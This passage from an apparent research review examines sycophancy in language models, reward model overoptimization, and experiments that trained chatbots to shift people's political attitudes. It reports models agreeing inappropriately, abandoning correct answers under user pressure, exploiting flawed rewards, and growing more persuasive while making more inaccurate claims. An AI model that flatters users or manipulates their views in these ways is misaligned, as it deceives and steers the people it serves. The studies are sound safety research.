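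Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these preferences, but they isolated the effect of the reward in a second experiment. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B on the same prompts. A language model scored each copy's replies against written criteria, and the scores served as the reward. The copies did not imitate logged replies, so differences between them came from the criteria. The researchers chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because they were likely to favor sycophancy. Some criteria emphasized one of these values, and others emphasized its opposite.

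After 1,000 training steps, copies rewarded for these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for copies trained on the opposite values. The difference grew throughout training and was in the same direction for all 20 values, whereas the direction varied with randomly chosen values. The reward therefore influenced sycophancy on its own, although the effect was modest and the experiment used only one model size.

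A model can also pick up a habit from logged data without any reward from users. For example, Yao and colleagues found that base models deferred to users' claims, a habit that must have come from the pretraining text. Fine-tuning examples can later carry a habit from one model to the next, as may have happened with creature metaphors in the GPT-5 series.

Sycophancy can increase after launch without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short profile of the user before each question, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad increase. A company that adds memory and trains on user ratings in the same update could easily attribute a rise in sycophancy to the wrong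 change.

Accounts of training on real conversations seldom give enough detail to separate these causes. Williams and colleagues cite public descriptions of such training at the chatbot companies Chai Research and Replika. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the only platforms known to optimize for user feedback. The overlap is a reason for concern, but it does not show that optimizing for feedback caused the harm.

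An experiment with four logs could separate the two causes. Two logs would contain mostly flattering replies and two mostly candid ones. Within each pair, users would rate flattery higher in one log and candor higher in the other. Training models of several sizes on each log would show whether capacity mainly strengthens imitation of the replies or pursuit of the ratings.

### Larger policies and imperfect rewards

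A reward model only approximates what people want, so training against it for too long can raise the scores it gives while the replies get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization. Shapira and colleagues leave it out of their analysis, which assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model of unlimited capacity. Their formula therefore has no term for model size.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested the effect of size directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and used the large one to measure true quality.

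"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started out better and gained less from the training. But the gap between the apparent and true scores was about the same for both, and true quality peaked after a similar amount of change from the starting model. Increasing the size of the reward model made overoptimization less severe.

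This is evidence against the idea that a larger chatbot always exploits a flawed reward more. But it covers only two sizes, and the scores do not show whether the models became more flattering. The large reward model also scored every reply by the same standard, so this test could not detect a chatbot that learns to treat susceptible users differently.

### Sycophancy by model size

Early studies suggested that larger models were more sycophantic. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models grew with size. But the writer nostalgebraist reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's pretrained models and found little or no sycophancy.

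More recent evidence on factual questions mostly supports the opposite conclusion. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters on questions that each model could answer correctly, adding pressure to choose a wrong answer. Models switched 55% of the time when an expert endorsed the wrong answer, but only 17% of the time when a very unsure user suggested it.

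A model switches to the wrong answer when a user's claim outweighs its initial preference for the correct one. If a small model favors the correct answer by 3 points and the claim pushes it 4 points toward the wrong one, it will switch. A larger model that starts with an 8-point preference will keep its answer even if the same claim pushes it 5 points. A lower rate of switching can therefore come from a stronger initial preference as well as from less deference to users.

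De Marez and colleagues found that, among models with post-training, larger ones switched answers less often, held correct answers more firmly, and responded less to pressure. Among models with only pretraining, the switching rate showed no clear trend with size. Larger ones held correct answers more firmly but were slightly more sensitive to pressure.

The effect of post-training also depended on model size. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 models before and after post-training, using each version's worst result across the kinds of pressure. Post-training made 17 of the models more resistant, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models should have become less resistant if preference training simply taught models to agree with users and larger models learned this better.

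Other tests found opposite effects of model size. *SycoPhantasy (2026)* found that sycophancy fell steeply with size in small models that process both images and text (the correlation between sycophancy and the logarithm of size was −0.96). *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases (2025)* found that total sycophancy rose with size in most such models. The second result is harder to interpret because the test used trick questions, which may have confused some of the models counted as sycophantic.

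*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) found that stronger models were more sycophantic when given wrong hints on hard math problems. GPT-3.5 never followed the hints on the hard problems but followed them 24% to 32% of the time on easier ones. The paper suggests that a model needs a certain level of ability to build a plausible argument for a wrong answer. It compares models of different overall ability, which may differ in more than size.

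These studies compare finished models that learned from different data, so none measures how size changes what a model inherits from a particular log. Factual tests may also miss the sycophancy that users reward most, such as excessive praise.

Resistance on a single question may not last through a conversation either. Yao and colleagues tested post-trained models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on questions they had answered correctly. The models adopted a wrong answer 12% to 52% of the time when the user suggested it alongside the question, but switched 61% to 100% of the time when the user suggested it after they had answered. Several models gave up their most firmly held answers almost as readily as their least firmly held ones. The firmer answers that De Marez and colleagues found in larger models might therefore offer little protection once a user objects.

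## Persuasion learned from recorded conversations

The chatbots in the last section learned to manipulate simulated users. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured how far chatbots could change the political attitudes of real people. They then used the recorded conversations to train other chatbots to be more persuasive. Larger models were more persuasive before this training, but there is no clear sign that they gained more from it.

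The question here closest to amplification is whether a larger model becomes more persuasive than the models that produced the log.

### How the experiments measured persuasion

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies with 42,357 people in the UK. The total participant count was 76,977 because some people took part more than once. The studies covered 19 language models and 707 political positions, such as cutting UK carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if living costs rise.

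Each participant rated one position on three scales from 0 to 100: how strongly they supported it, whether it was a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether it would have good consequences. They then exchanged between two and ten messages with a chatbot and rated the position again on the same scales. The chatbot was told to argue for the position, usually with one of eight strategies, such as presenting facts or telling stories. In the control group, most people chatted about something unrelated, such as cats or dogs.

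The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final attitudes, adjusted for their initial ones. If the persuaded group ends at 69 and the control group at 60, the effect is 9 points. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Every persuading chatbot had instructions to persuade, so the experiments measure the ability to persuade. They do not show whether a model trained on persuasive conversations would try to change people's minds without being asked.

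Chatbots can change people's behavior as well as their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found sizable effects on real behavior, including signing petitions and donating to charity.

### Larger models start out more persuasive

To compare sizes fairly, Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. They measured scale by pretraining computation. Each tenfold increase raised the persuasive effect by an estimated 1.83 points (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25), or 1.59 points when they included commercial models.

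Pretraining computation depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The Llama models give a cleaner comparison of model sizes because all of them were trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Their effect on attitudes rose from 5.24 points with 8 billion parameters to 8.70 with 405 billion, or about 2 points for each tenfold increase in size. The pattern was less regular in Qwen1.5, where models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on equal amounts of data, moved attitudes by 5.44, 4.89 and 7.35 points.

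Among commercial models alone, persuasiveness did not vary reliably with scale, and post-training seemed to matter more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are equal in scale. They estimate that increasing pretraining computation a hundredfold would add only 3.19 points. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which is thought to be considerably larger.

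In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) showed 25,982 people in the US either no message or a single message written by a person or by one of 24 language models. The models' persuasive effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 points per tenfold increase and 0.9 per doubling. Going from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters therefore adds as much as going from 100 billion to 200 billion.

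The researchers also scored whether each message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Larger models did this more reliably, and once the analysis accounted for it, size no longer predicted persuasiveness. Small models may therefore have been less persuasive mainly because they failed more often to produce a usable argument. The largest models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected further increases in size to make single messages little more persuasive. This limit may not apply to conversations, which were 41% more persuasive than a single message in the later experiments when GPT-4o wrote both.

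### Two ways to learn from the log

Hackenburg and colleagues used the log from the first of the three conversation studies in two ways. For imitation, they selected examples of successful persuasion. They discarded conversations with the least persuasive models and predicted each remaining participant's final attitude from their initial attitude, the issue and personal details such as age and party. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction, and used SFT to train Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters on 9,270 of them. Judging by the sample sizes, about three-quarters of the conversations eligible for selection were with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

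To select replies, they trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations, including unsuccessful ones. It learned to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole conversation would be. (The article describes these as conversations with GPT-4o. The supplement describes them as all the data from the first study, which is probably right because GPT-4o tried to persuade people in only about 33,000 conversations.) At each turn of a new conversation, the Llama model wrote 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This changed the replies people saw without changing the Llama model's weights.

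The second study tested both methods on new participants:

| Method | Llama, 8 billion | Gain | Llama, 405 billion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.93 | | 7.64 | |
| Imitation | 6.72 | +0.79 | 7.81 | +0.17 |
| Reply selection | 8.97 | +3.04 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| Both | 9.07 | +3.14 | 9.93 | +2.29 |

Across both sizes, reply selection added 2.32 points on average. Imitation added only 0.26, which could easily be chance.

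The way the researchers chose successful conversations may explain why imitation helped so little. The standard errors imply that final attitudes varied by about 15 points around the values predicted from initial attitudes. With that much variation, the top quarter of conversations would average about 19 points above the prediction, while the best and worst of GPT-4o's eight strategies differed by only about 3 points. Many of the selected conversations may therefore have succeeded because of the person rather than the chatbot's arguments. The reward model had the advantage of learning from far more conversations and, like the value-based methods for logged actions, from failures as well as successes.

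The comparison may also slightly understate the effect of imitation. According to the supplement, the models without imitation training received one of the eight strategies, but the supplement lists none for the imitators. The strategies in that study were on average about half a point more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade.

Imitation worked better in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). The experiment started with a model that was misaligned from previous training on conspiracy material. SFT on persuasive data increased the attitude change the model produced by 73%, or 0.30 standard deviations. Subsequent preference optimization brought no clear further improvement. The two experiments used different starting models and training data, so the poor result for imitation in Llama may not apply elsewhere.

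### Whether the larger model gained more

The smaller Llama model gained more from every method, but the differences are too small to support a conclusion. For reply selection, the difference in gains was 0.92 points, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points by a rough calculation from the standard errors. Hackenburg and colleagues report no test of whether the gains depended on model size. Either model could have a modest advantage, but these results provide no evidence that a larger model gains more persuasiveness from the same log.

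The larger model was still more persuasive after training, by 1.09 points with imitation and 0.79 points with reply selection. It had led by 1.71 points before training, so training did not create its advantage.

Reply selection also makes it harder to say how large each system was. Both Llama models relied on the same GPT-4o reward model, so that part of each system did not vary in size. The 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4o only when a version of GPT-4o chose its replies. Fine-tuning alone left it at 6.72 points, compared with 8.55 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in the same study. These results qualify Hackenburg's statement, in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, that very small models can be fine-tuned to match the persuasiveness of massive commercial ones.

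### Whether the trained models surpassed the log

That version of GPT-4o is also the best available baseline for the log because it took part in most of the conversations eligible for imitation. The selected conversations would be a poor baseline because the researchers chose them for unusually large changes in attitude, some of which were probably due to chance.

Neither imitator reached the 8.55 points of GPT-4o, the main model in the log. The larger one came closer, at 7.81, but it was already at 7.64 before imitation training. In this experiment, imitation therefore did not amplify GPT-4o's persuasiveness at either model size.

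With reply selection, the smaller model scored 0.42 points above GPT-4o and the larger one 1.21 points above it. Even the larger difference is just within a rough 1.3-point margin of error, so it only suggests that a trained model surpassed the recorded conversations. Using the reward model to choose among GPT-4o's own replies had no clear effect on its score, which went from 8.55 to 8.40 points.

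Reply selection added 0.63 points on average for commercial models, generally less than it added for the Llama models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial post-training makes a model's possible replies more alike, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from. The result therefore does not show that selection becomes less useful as models grow.

### The cost to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and a web-search version of the model to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. On a sample of 198 messages, the scores correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers.

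Larger open models were more accurate as well as more persuasive. The share of accurate claims ranged from 40% for the smallest Qwen model to 74% for the largest Llama model, and rose by about 5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in computation. The two training methods had opposite effects on accuracy:

| Average change in the Llama models | Imitation | Reply selection |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | +0.26 points | +2.32 points |
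| Claims per conversation | +0.42 | +1.15 |
| Share of claims that were accurate | +4.89 points | −2.22 points |

The imitators may have picked up some of GPT-4o's accuracy along with its style. In the first study, 85% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate, a much higher share than for either Llama model. The lack of assigned strategies could also have helped, because instructions to present facts tended to make models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged these effects over the two Llama models, so their results do not show whether persuasion training reduces accuracy more or less in the larger model than in the smaller one.

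The loss of accuracy seems to be a side effect of making more claims. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from making fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, while the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. False claims did not appear to persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, its accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive.

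Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective model, strategy and training would move attitudes by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average chatbot they tested. It would also make 22.5 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. Of those claims, 30% would be inaccurate instead of 16%, or about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

A later experiment casts doubt on how widely the advice to use facts applies. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer commercial models on two US political issues, with 19,145 participants. In the first of their two studies, they used the same instruction to present facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 slightly more persuasive, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect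 on the share of people taking the chatbot's side from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. A strategy that was persuasive in one model's logged conversations may therefore work less well for another model.
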